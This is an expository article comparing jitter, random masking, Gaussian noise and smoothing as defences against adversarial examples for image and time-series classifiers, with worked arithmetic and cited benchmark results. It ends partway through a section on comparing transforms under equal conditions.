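# Data augmentation as a defence against adversarial examples: jitter, random masking, Gaussian noise and smoothing compared

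## What is an adversarial example, and where can a transform be placed to stop it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In an early demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet put it in a different class. Models that classify time series, such as medical signals, share prices and weather records, have the same weakness.

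The defence with the best record is to train the model on adversarial examples, which takes a great deal of computing. Another proposal, which takes much less, is to alter the input before it reaches the model, in the hope that the attack does not survive. Four transforms are often used for this: jitter (small random changes to the values), random masking (blanking out random values or stretches), Gaussian noise, and smoothing (replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours). Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, proposed all four as one family, with two versions of masking, and the slowest added only 14% to training time. Whether a transform stops an attack depends on how the attacker searches, what the attacker knows, and at what stage of the model's life the transform is applied.

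### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier with weights θ has a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by changing the input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation added to the input x, and the budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies x + δ. The budget keeps the change small enough that the true class should stay the same. Without it, the attacker could replace an image of a dog with one of a cat.

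There are three common ways to measure whether a perturbation is small. Suppose an attacker changes a time series of four values from (0.20, 0.50, 0.40, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.50, 0.36, 0.90). The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, 0.04. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ0 size is the number of values changed, 2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 could also shift all four values by 0.04, for an ℓ2 size of 0.08. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of 2 could set any two values to anything legal but could not change the others.

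So a result under one budget is weak evidence about robustness under another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 of the brightness range. Each image has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

### One gradient step, or many

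The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the maximisation in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the gradient for the series above is (0.5, −0.1, −2.0, 0.3) and ε is 0.04. The attack raises the first and last points and lowers the middle two, giving (0.24, 0.46, 0.36, 0.94). If the loss were linear in this region, it would rise by 0.04 × (0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.3) = 0.116.

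Every term in that sum is positive, which is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

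Real networks are not linear, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Line by line:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point xᵗ, not at the original.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
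4. Project back (the Π in the formula): if a value has drifted further than ε from where it began, return it to the edge of the budget. With ε at 0.04, a first point that reaches 0.245 goes back to 0.24.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. On CIFAR-10 they let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, in steps of size 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several sample images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture depends on the attacker having useful gradients, which a random or non-differentiable transform in front of the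 network can remove.

FGSM alone is a poor test of a defence. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, they had no robustness to PGD. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linear networks are, not as a serious attack for evaluating defences.

### What the attacker knows

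Four kinds of attacker appear in the literature, here in rough order of what they know about the defended system.

- The unaware attacker may hold the model's weights but computes the attack as if no transform stood in front of it. Carlini and colleagues regard surviving this attacker as a bare minimum that in no way suggests a working defence.
- The attacker with a surrogate has no access to the target. They train or download a similar model, attack that one, and submit the result. Such transfer attacks work because the same adversarial example often fools models with different architectures and training data.
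- The query attacker sends chosen inputs to the target and uses the answers (probabilities, or just the winning label) to work out which changes help. Those answers have already passed through the defence.
- The adaptive white-box attacker knows the weights and the transform, and designs the attack around both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, grant this attacker the distribution of any random settings but not the draws made at test time. The attacker can average gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, EOT) or put a smooth stand-in where a step has no usable gradient (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

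Papers use "black-box" to mean different things. Mądry and colleagues use it for surrogate attacks, whereas Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, use it only for query attacks and call surrogate attacks grey-box.

An attacker's knowledge of a network can greatly affect how much damage an attack does. One network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but seven-step PGD with full access to the network cut that to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training. Reporting only the last figure would have made the network seem nearly invulnerable.

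Researchers disagree about which attacker to plan for. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because owners guard their weights. They also think query limits can handle most query attacks, which leaves transfer attacks as the main threat. Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Fresh random draws can serve as that key, so a defender may keep them secret but must assume the attacker knows that a smoothing filter is in use.

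The stricter standard, robustness to a white-box attacker, seems right for judging a transform because it implies robustness to weaker attackers, but not the reverse. Data from Fenaux and colleagues also show how little information an attacker needs. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target in being defended or undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, even the least effective defended surrogate did 4.61 percentage points more damage than undefended ones. Secrecy therefore helps the defender, but robustness that depends on it is lost once an attacker learns the secret.

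### Four places for a transform

Let f be the model and t a transform. If t has random settings, they are drawn anew each time it is used. The same t can be used in four ways.

| Use | Model trains on | Prediction for input x | What a white-box attacker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | t(x) | f(x) | an ordinary network with exact gradients |
| Test time only | x | f(t(x)) | gradients that must pass through t |
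| Both | t(x) | f(t(x)) | the same, but the network has learned to cope with t |
| Test time, many draws | x or t(x) | a vote or average over many f(t(x)) | a nearly stable output, at many times the computing cost |

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, belongs in the last row, where the vote can support a mathematical guarantee.

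Papers often call all four "data augmentation", but a success in one row is not evidence for another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training-only noise by training networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST set) with random noise as large as the attack budget, then attacking with FGSM. A network trained without noise got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Adding or subtracting the full budget at random on each pixel during training gave 86.2% errors, and uniform noise gave 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced errors to 17.9%. Random noise made little difference because random pushes cancel, so the training images were seldom shifted in the direction that causes errors. This result does not apply to noise added at test time, which falls on an input the attacker has already perturbed and may also spoil the attacker's gradients.

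Conversely, if a random transform defeats PGD at test time, we can't infer that the weights would be more robust with the transform switched off. The transform may have destroyed the perturbation, or PGD may have failed only because it computed each gradient from a draw the model will never use again. When the defender takes a vote over many draws, the output varies little between runs, so any protection that came from the attacker's uncertainty about a single draw mostly disappears.

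Han's experiments show how much placement matters even before an attack. The transforms there act as a layer in front of the network in both training and testing. On the UCR archive, 128 time series datasets, an undefended InceptionTime network had a clean accuracy of 82.3%. One network that picked at random among the five transforms and no transform on every pass scored 62.1%. Six separate networks, one for each of those options, with their outputs averaged, scored 83.9%. The ingredients are identical and the results differ by more than 20 points. (The average runs over six networks, not over many draws of one transform, so some of the gain probably comes from combining models and would appear without any defence in mind. Han also measured clean accuracy five times and averaged the scores, which steadies the measurement but changes no prediction.)

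### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the defender runs PGD against the current weights for each batch, replaces the inputs with the resulting adversarial examples, and updates the weights to classify them correctly. Each update changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs new attacks. The defender adds nothing at test time, so an attacker can compute the network's true gradients. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, they found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or random. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

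Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every weight update needs extra gradient computations, seven of them if PGD takes seven steps. Han used 40 steps, and training took about 22 times as long as for the undefended network. One-step versions are faster, but their robust accuracy can collapse without warning. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with FGSM at a budget of 16/255 had 74.61% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

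The usual scoreboard is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. These are CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| Top entry, from 2024, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
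| Vision transformer, 2026, with 50 million synthetic images | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |

The last row comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), where training used ten PGD steps per update for 2,000 epochs. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the paper's best robust accuracy was 56.42% at a budget of 4/255, with 76.30% accuracy on clean images.

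Huang and colleagues explain that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness at test time, including input transforms with random settings, because adaptive attacks frequently break them and evaluating them reliably takes more work. Robust accuracy is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. One model in the 2025 work on catastrophic overfitting scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

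### Two accuracies, read together

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Either measure can mislead on its own. An ordinarily trained model has high clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, while a useless model that gives every input the same answer loses no accuracy under attack.

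Some studies measure robustness only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which makes models with low clean accuracy look more robust. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy scores 50% on this measure, while a model with 60% clean accuracy and the same 45% robust accuracy scores 75%.

Measuring how much clean accuracy a defence loses also requires an undefended model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar architecture, and 12.01 points below that of the best undefended model.

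Whether that is a fair price depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of inputs is under attack, overall accuracy is (1 − p) × clean + p × robust. By this sum, the network from Mądry and colleagues beats ordinary training once about 15% of inputs are hostile, and the leaderboard's top entry does so at about 1.5%. Set against the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, at 99.50% clean and presumably near zero under attack, the top entry needs about 7%. (This treats all errors as equally costly, which in security they seldom are.)

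The transforms that need little compute also lower accuracy on clean inputs. In Han's tests with a single transform in both training and testing, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.3% with smoothing, 77.9% with random masking of single points, 77.3% with jitter, 75.9% with Gaussian noise and 75.2% with masking of whole segments. Adversarial training lowered it to 80.7%, a smaller drop than with any of the transforms except smoothing.

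## What does each transform do to the input, and what is it expected to disrupt?

The five transforms that Han tested each take a series x of n values and return a series x′ of the same length. In slightly simplified notation, they work like this:

- Jitter: for each point, draw mᵢ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable), and draw uᵢ uniformly between −a and a. Then x′ᵢ = xᵢ + mᵢuᵢ, so only points with mᵢ = 1 receive noise.
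- Pointwise masking: draw mᵢ in the same way and set x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ, which blanks each point with probability p.
- Segment masking: draw random start points and lengths, up to a chosen total length, and set every point inside a segment to zero. The counterpart for an image blanks a rectangular patch.
- Gaussian noise: draw ηᵢ for every point from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and set x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ηᵢ.
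- Kernel smoothing: compute a set of bell-shaped weights kⱼ, scale them to sum to 1, and replace each value with the weighted average of the values around it (a convolution):

$$x'_i = \sum_j k_j\, x_{i+j}, \qquad k_j = \frac{e^{-j^2/2s^2}}{\sum_l e^{-l^2/2s^2}}$$

The width s sets how far the averaging reaches. With three weights and s of about 0.85, the kernel is (¼, ½, ¼).

This table gives the average of each output value over many random draws, and the variance around that average.

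| Transform | Average of x′ᵢ | Variance of x′ᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | xᵢ | pa²/3 |
| Pointwise masking | (1 − p)xᵢ | p(1 − p)xᵢ² |
| Segment masking, where pᵢ is the chance that a segment covers point i | (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ² |
| Gaussian noise | xᵢ | σ² |
| Kernel smoothing | the weighted average itself | 0 |

Jitter and Gaussian noise are close relatives. Jitter that hits three quarters of the points with noise of up to ±0.2 has the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The difference is that jitter leaves some points alone and never moves any point further than a, while Gaussian noise moves every point and occasionally moves one a long way. (At Han's settings jitter was the stronger of the two, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against 0.3, and the attacker could change each value by only 0.1.)

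Unlike the effect of noise, the effect of masking depends on the input. Masking sets values to zero, so it changes large values most and leaves existing zeros unchanged. It also shrinks the input on average, which noise does not. At the same masking rate, segment masking and pointwise masking have the same variance at each point, but segment masking removes neighbouring points together. A network can often infer a single missing point from the points beside it, but a missing stretch is harder to infer. This may explain why Han's networks lost more clean accuracy when segment masking removed up to a quarter of each series than when pointwise masking removed half.

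### Two words with several meanings

In work on images, "jitter" often means random changes of colour or position. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) uses the word for small offsets in cropping and resizing, mild changes to the brightness curve, and shifts of the grid on which JPEG compression works. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known defence of this type. It resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame, which gives 12,528 possible results. Changes like these move the perturbation along with the picture instead of adding anything to it, so results for them don't necessarily apply to jitter in Han's sense.

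"Smoothing" causes more trouble. Kernel smoothing averages neighbouring values within one input, and the model then classifies the result once. Randomized smoothing averages the classifier's decisions over neighbouring inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

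Here f is the original classifier, and g takes a vote over f's predictions on noisy copies of x. The noise makes these copies look grainy rather than blurred. The vote can support guarantees called certified radii, which blurring an input does not provide.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library that uses "smoothing" in two further senses. Its "label smoothing" softens the training labels without changing the inputs, while its "spatial smoothing" is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. A median filter handles outliers differently from a weighted average. For the series (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5), a three-point median returns 0.5 everywhere, while a weighted average with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) leaves 0.7 in the middle and raises the points on either side to 0.6. A median filter should therefore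 do better against an attacker who changes a few values a lot, and results for one filter are only a rough guide to the other.

### What proponents expect

The usual argument for adding noise is that adversarial perturbations are fragile because the attacker tuned each value to the network, so a larger random disturbance should disrupt them. Cohen and colleagues give a version of this argument as one interpretation of randomized smoothing, in which large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones. But their method takes a vote over many noisy copies, and it is less clear why a single noisy copy should help.

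For masking the expectation is more literal, since it deletes part of the perturbation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, masked random features in both training and testing, and worked out what this does to an attacker who knows the masking rate but not the mask. Write I for the defender's mask, with 1 for each value it keeps and 0 for each value it blanks. The attacker draws a mask I* of their own and computes the gradient through it. The gradient is zero wherever I* blanks the input, so the perturbation covers only the values that I* keeps. The defender's mask then deletes some of those as well:

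$$(x + \delta \odot I^*)\odot I = x\odot I + \delta\odot I^*\odot I$$

If each mask keeps a share q of the values, about q² of the perturbation and q of the signal survive. Masking half the values therefore leaves about a quarter of the perturbation and half of the signal. Wang and colleagues masked 80% of the features in their malware detector, which leaves about 4% of such a perturbation and 20% of the signal. When the attacker could switch on at most 10 of 10,000 features per program, the detector's accuracy on attacked programs was 62.3% with masking and 30.0% without.

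But the q² rate assumes the attacker uses only one mask. An attacker who averages the gradient over many masks gets a usable value for every feature and can perturb all of them. The attack and the signal then both survive at rate q, so masking no longer weakens the attack more than the signal.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) points out that a mask covering few features will seldom hit the ones the attacker changed, and cites an attack that altered only 0.0004% of the features. If an attack relies on three altered values and the defender masks 10% of values at random, the chance of masking all three is one in a thousand.

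Smoothing relies on the assumption that perturbations vary sharply from one value to the next while the real signal changes slowly. If this holds, averaging neighbouring values will remove the perturbation and keep the signal. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) gives this reason for applying a Gaussian blur and then a median filter to ultrasound scans. Nicolae and colleagues explain JPEG compression similarly, as selective blurring that removes high frequencies.

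In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) describe the general aim of a filter as merging many different inputs into one, which leaves the attacker fewer to choose from. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), adds that attacks seeking the smallest successful change are easy to filter out partly because that change is so small. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering and smoothing can lose information, and instead combine the network's features from several slightly shifted copies of the image.

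Randomness itself is also expected to leave the attacker always working from an out-of-date gradient. Xie and colleagues reason that an attacker optimises against one random draw and then faces another, and that beating all 12,528 patterns at once is computationally impossible. *MOAT* (2026), which defends vision transformers against inputs designed to slow them down, makes the weaker claim that random resizing forces the attacker to average gradients over many draws, which takes longer.

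Han states the stale-gradient argument as a theorem. In simplified form, let gₜ be the gradient of the model's output through the random draw at step t. Without a transform, a small step along the gradient g changes the output in proportion to g·g = ‖g‖². With a random transform, the attacker steps along the old gradient gₜ₋₁ while the model responds according to the new one, so the change is proportional to

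$$g_t \cdot g_{t-1} = \|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Han expects them to point in different directions, which makes the cosine less than 1 and the attack weaker.

The weak point in Han's argument is that it never quantifies the angle, which depends heavily on the transform. Kernel smoothing involves no random draw, so its gradient can't become outdated. Adding noise to the input alters how the output depends on the attacker's changes only if the network has a different slope at the new noisy point. If the network is close to linear over that distance, the old gradient is as good as the new one. Only masking changes the gradient directly, by setting some of its entries to zero.

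### Four values by hand

We can check some of these expectations with arithmetic. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (3, −1, 3, −1) and assigns a series x to class A when its score w·x is above zero. The series x = (0.12, 0.04, 0.12, 0.04) belongs to class A and scores 0.36 − 0.04 + 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.64, so the classifier is right.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the score most by moving each value the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 0.8, to −0.16, so the classifier mislabels the input.

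If we mirror the attacked series at its ends so that every point has two neighbours, smoothing it with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) removes the perturbation. At the first point, the perturbation becomes ½ × (−0.1) + ¼ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0, and it cancels in the same way at the other three. The smoothed series is 0.08 at every point, the same as the smoothed clean series, so the answer is right again. But smoothing does not change a constant perturbation of −0.1, because ½ × (−0.1) + ¼ × (−0.1) + ¼ × (−0.1) = −0.1.

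| Perturbation | Score without smoothing | Score with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Alternating between −0.1 and +0.1 | −0.16 (wrong) | 0.32 |
| Constant −0.1 | 0.24 | −0.08 (wrong) |

The alternating attack fools only the plain classifier, and the constant attack fools only the smoothed one. Smoothing also halves the clean score, because the original series has a small zigzag that counts towards class A.

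This kernel multiplies a wave that repeats every T points by cos²(π/T). A wave with a period of two points disappears, one with a period of four loses half its height, and one with a period of ten keeps 90%. A kernel this narrow therefore removes little of a perturbation that an attacker has spread into slow waves. A wider kernel removes slower waves, along with any part of the signal that varies at the same rate.

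There are six ways to mask two of the four values. Averaged over all six, masking halves the clean score from 0.64 to 0.32 and the attacked score from −0.16 to −0.08. The attack's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the signal it has to overcome also halves. Five of the six masks give the right answer on the clean series, and only one does on the attacked series.

Gaussian noise doesn't change the average score because its effects cancel on average, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. The attack therefore still lowers the expected score by the full 0.8. But the noise does make individual scores vary. With σ = 0.1, their standard deviation is 0.1 × √(9 + 1 + 9 + 1) ≈ 0.45, and the classifier is right 92% of the time on the clean series and 36% of the time on the attacked one. With σ = 0.3, it is right 68% and 45% of the time, respectively. More noise corrects more attacked inputs, but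 only because it makes every answer more random.

### What is left for a linear classifier

A majority vote over many noisy copies removes the randomness of classifying a single copy, along with the correct answers that randomness sometimes gives on adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the original classifier is linear with two classes, the smoothed classifier g is identical to it, whatever the noise level. The noise changes the score by w·η, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so the noisy score is above zero more than half the time exactly when the original score is above zero. The vote therefore returns the original answer, including the wrong answer on an adversarial example. The same argument works for any symmetric noise, so it also applies to jitter.

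For other models, the average F(x) = E[f(T(x))] may differ from the original classifier f, but it is still a fixed target for an attacker because it is deterministic for any random transform T (*Stochastic Security*, 2020).

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, follow a linear classifier through the whole life of such a defence. The input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the undefended classifier just takes its sign. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The nonzero mean stands for the way many transforms shift inputs away from what the model was trained on. Retraining then moves the decision threshold to match the shift, and finally a majority vote steadies the answers. With σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, their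 formulas give these figures:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, all inputs | Robust accuracy, only inputs correct before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Noise cut robust accuracy over all inputs by more than 8 points. It seems to add 3.5 points of robustness on the measure in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use, but only because that measure inflates the robustness of any model with low clean accuracy. Retraining and voting then remove this apparent gain. In the companion article *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) likewise attribute the "robustness" of random transforms to the errors they introduce.

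Unlike the other transforms, kernel smoothing isn't random and does change the classifier. If the smoothing is written as a matrix K, the score of a smoothed input is w·(Kx) = (Kᵀw)·x, so smoothing the input is equivalent to using the weights Kᵀw on the raw input. In the four-point example, these weights are (1.25, 1.75, 0.75, 0.25). An attacker who knows the kernel can calculate them without averaging or guessing, see that all four are positive, and lower every input value. The smallest budget that flips the answer is 0.08 both before smoothing (0.64/8) and after it (0.32/4).

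The tie is exact only because of the numbers chosen, but something similar happens with real networks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked a model with a built-in median filter. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples were no more distorted on average than those for a model without the filter.

With other numbers, smoothing could have helped or hurt. It helps if the class depends only on slow changes in the input but the weights also respond to fast ones. Smoothing then removes the response to fast changes, which was useful mainly to the attacker, so even an attacker who knows about the smoothing needs a larger perturbation. But the result is still a linear classifier, and the defender could have trained one with the same effective weights without smoothing.

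If the defender averages the scores over many masks and the classifier has no constant term, as in the example, masking multiplies every score by the same factor and so changes no decisions. A majority vote over masks instead limits the influence of any single value. When each copy keeps fewer than half of the points, an attacker who changes one value, by any amount, can affect only a minority of the copies. This gives some protection against an attacker who can change only a few values (a small ℓ0 budget), but little against one who changes every value slightly.

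When a small perturbation is spread over the whole input, noise and masking give a linear classifier no real protection from an attacker who accounts for them, and smoothing helps only as much as changing the classifier's weights would. Any further benefit for a neural network must come from the network's nonlinearity, from retraining, or from the attacker not knowing about the transforms.

A network's nonlinearity can matter because its average answer around a point may differ from its answer at the point itself, and randomized smoothing uses this difference. Retraining can matter because a network trained on noisy, masked or blurred inputs has different weights. The attacker's ignorance of the transform can account for a large share of the measured robustness on its own. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on web-shop pages read by AI agents. Adding Gaussian noise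 gave a robust accuracy of 39.6% against attackers who did not know about it, but only 12.1% when the attacker averaged over two noise draws per step. Both figures are rough because the test covered only 60 pages, but their intervals (28.3% to 51.3% and 5.0% to 20.0%) do not overlap.

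## Why do these transforms seem to work when the attacker ignores them?

In 2016 and 2017, several research groups found that simple image processing undid most adversarial examples if the attacker had computed them for the network without that processing. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) measured this with a destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the model no longer misclassifies after a transform. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had destruction rates of up to 80–90% against iterative attacks. One-step FGSM examples survived more often, and changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of them.

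### The early successes

Xu and colleagues tested a median filter and colour-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels (16 levels with 4 bits). They took 100 images per dataset that the model classified correctly and ran eleven attacks on them. Besides FGSM, these included the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without the random start) and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes. They also included the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, measured by a chosen norm. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the Carlini–Wagner attacks aiming at the next class in the list:

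| Attack | ℓ2 length of perturbation | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, 4-bit colour | Accuracy, 2 × 2 median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| BIM | 0.37 | 8% | 29% | 56% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 2% | 72% | 83% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.45 | 0% | 69% | 84% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.29 | 0% | 84% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 | 2.10 | 0% | 7% | 88% |

The ℓ0 attack makes large changes to about 2% of the pixels. Rounding cannot undo changes that large, but a median filter can remove them as outliers. FGSM and BIM survive filtering most often. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' larger perturbations, but that can't be the whole reason, because BIM's perturbation is smaller than that of the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack. Another reason may be that FGSM and BIM use their whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, while the other attacks look for the smallest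 change that works.

The median filter lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 89.3%. Xu and colleagues used the filters to build a detector, rather than proposing any single filter as a defence. The detector flags an input if the model's output changes too much after filtering, and it caught about 85% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with about 5% false alarms. To explain why one filter is not enough, they describe an attack on a filter that rounds every pixel to black or white. The attacker sets each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so a person sees plain grey while the model receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

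Xie and colleagues reported an even fuller recovery with random resizing and padding. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly and attacked the Inception-v3 network without its random step. The ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack cut accuracy to 0%. With the random step on, accuracy on the same adversarial images was 96.9%, close to the 97.3% on clean ones. In a smaller test, enlarging the image by a single pixel restored accuracy to 97.8%. FGSM was again harder to undo, and at its largest budget accuracy recovered only to 52.4%.

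Xie and colleagues' entry in a 2017 competition added the random step to an adversarially trained network and averaged over 30 random patterns. It came second of 107 with a score of 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. But they also tested an attacker who knew about the random step and tried to fool 21 fixed patterns at once. Against this attacker, Inception-v3's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell to 62.9%.

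Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transforms on ImageNet:

- averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops;
- reducing colour depth to 3 bits;
- JPEG compression;
- total variation minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits them (in effect, random masking followed by a repair);
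- image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs.

Their best defences stopped 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. Neither attacker took the transform into account. The grey-box attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transform. The black-box attacker worked on an ordinarily trained network, while the defender used another trained on transformed images. When the defender used an ordinary network and applied the transform only at test time, accuracy under attack was 40–60% with random crops and 30–40% with quilting and total variation minimisation, compared with 76% on clean images.

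Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with adversarial training. Against DeepFool, their best combination scored 51.5% and the adversarially trained network scored 1.8%, but that network had trained only on FGSM examples, so it was a weak baseline. Athalye and colleagues later defeated both the random resizing and Guo and colleagues' transforms with attacks designed to account for them.

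### Size matters more than kind

These studies used different networks, attacks and budgets, so we can't use them to tell whether one transform is better than another. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared several transforms under the same conditions in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 40-step PGD and an ImageNet network with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and tuned both attacks to keep the perturbation small. Without a defence, accuracy under these attacks was 0%.

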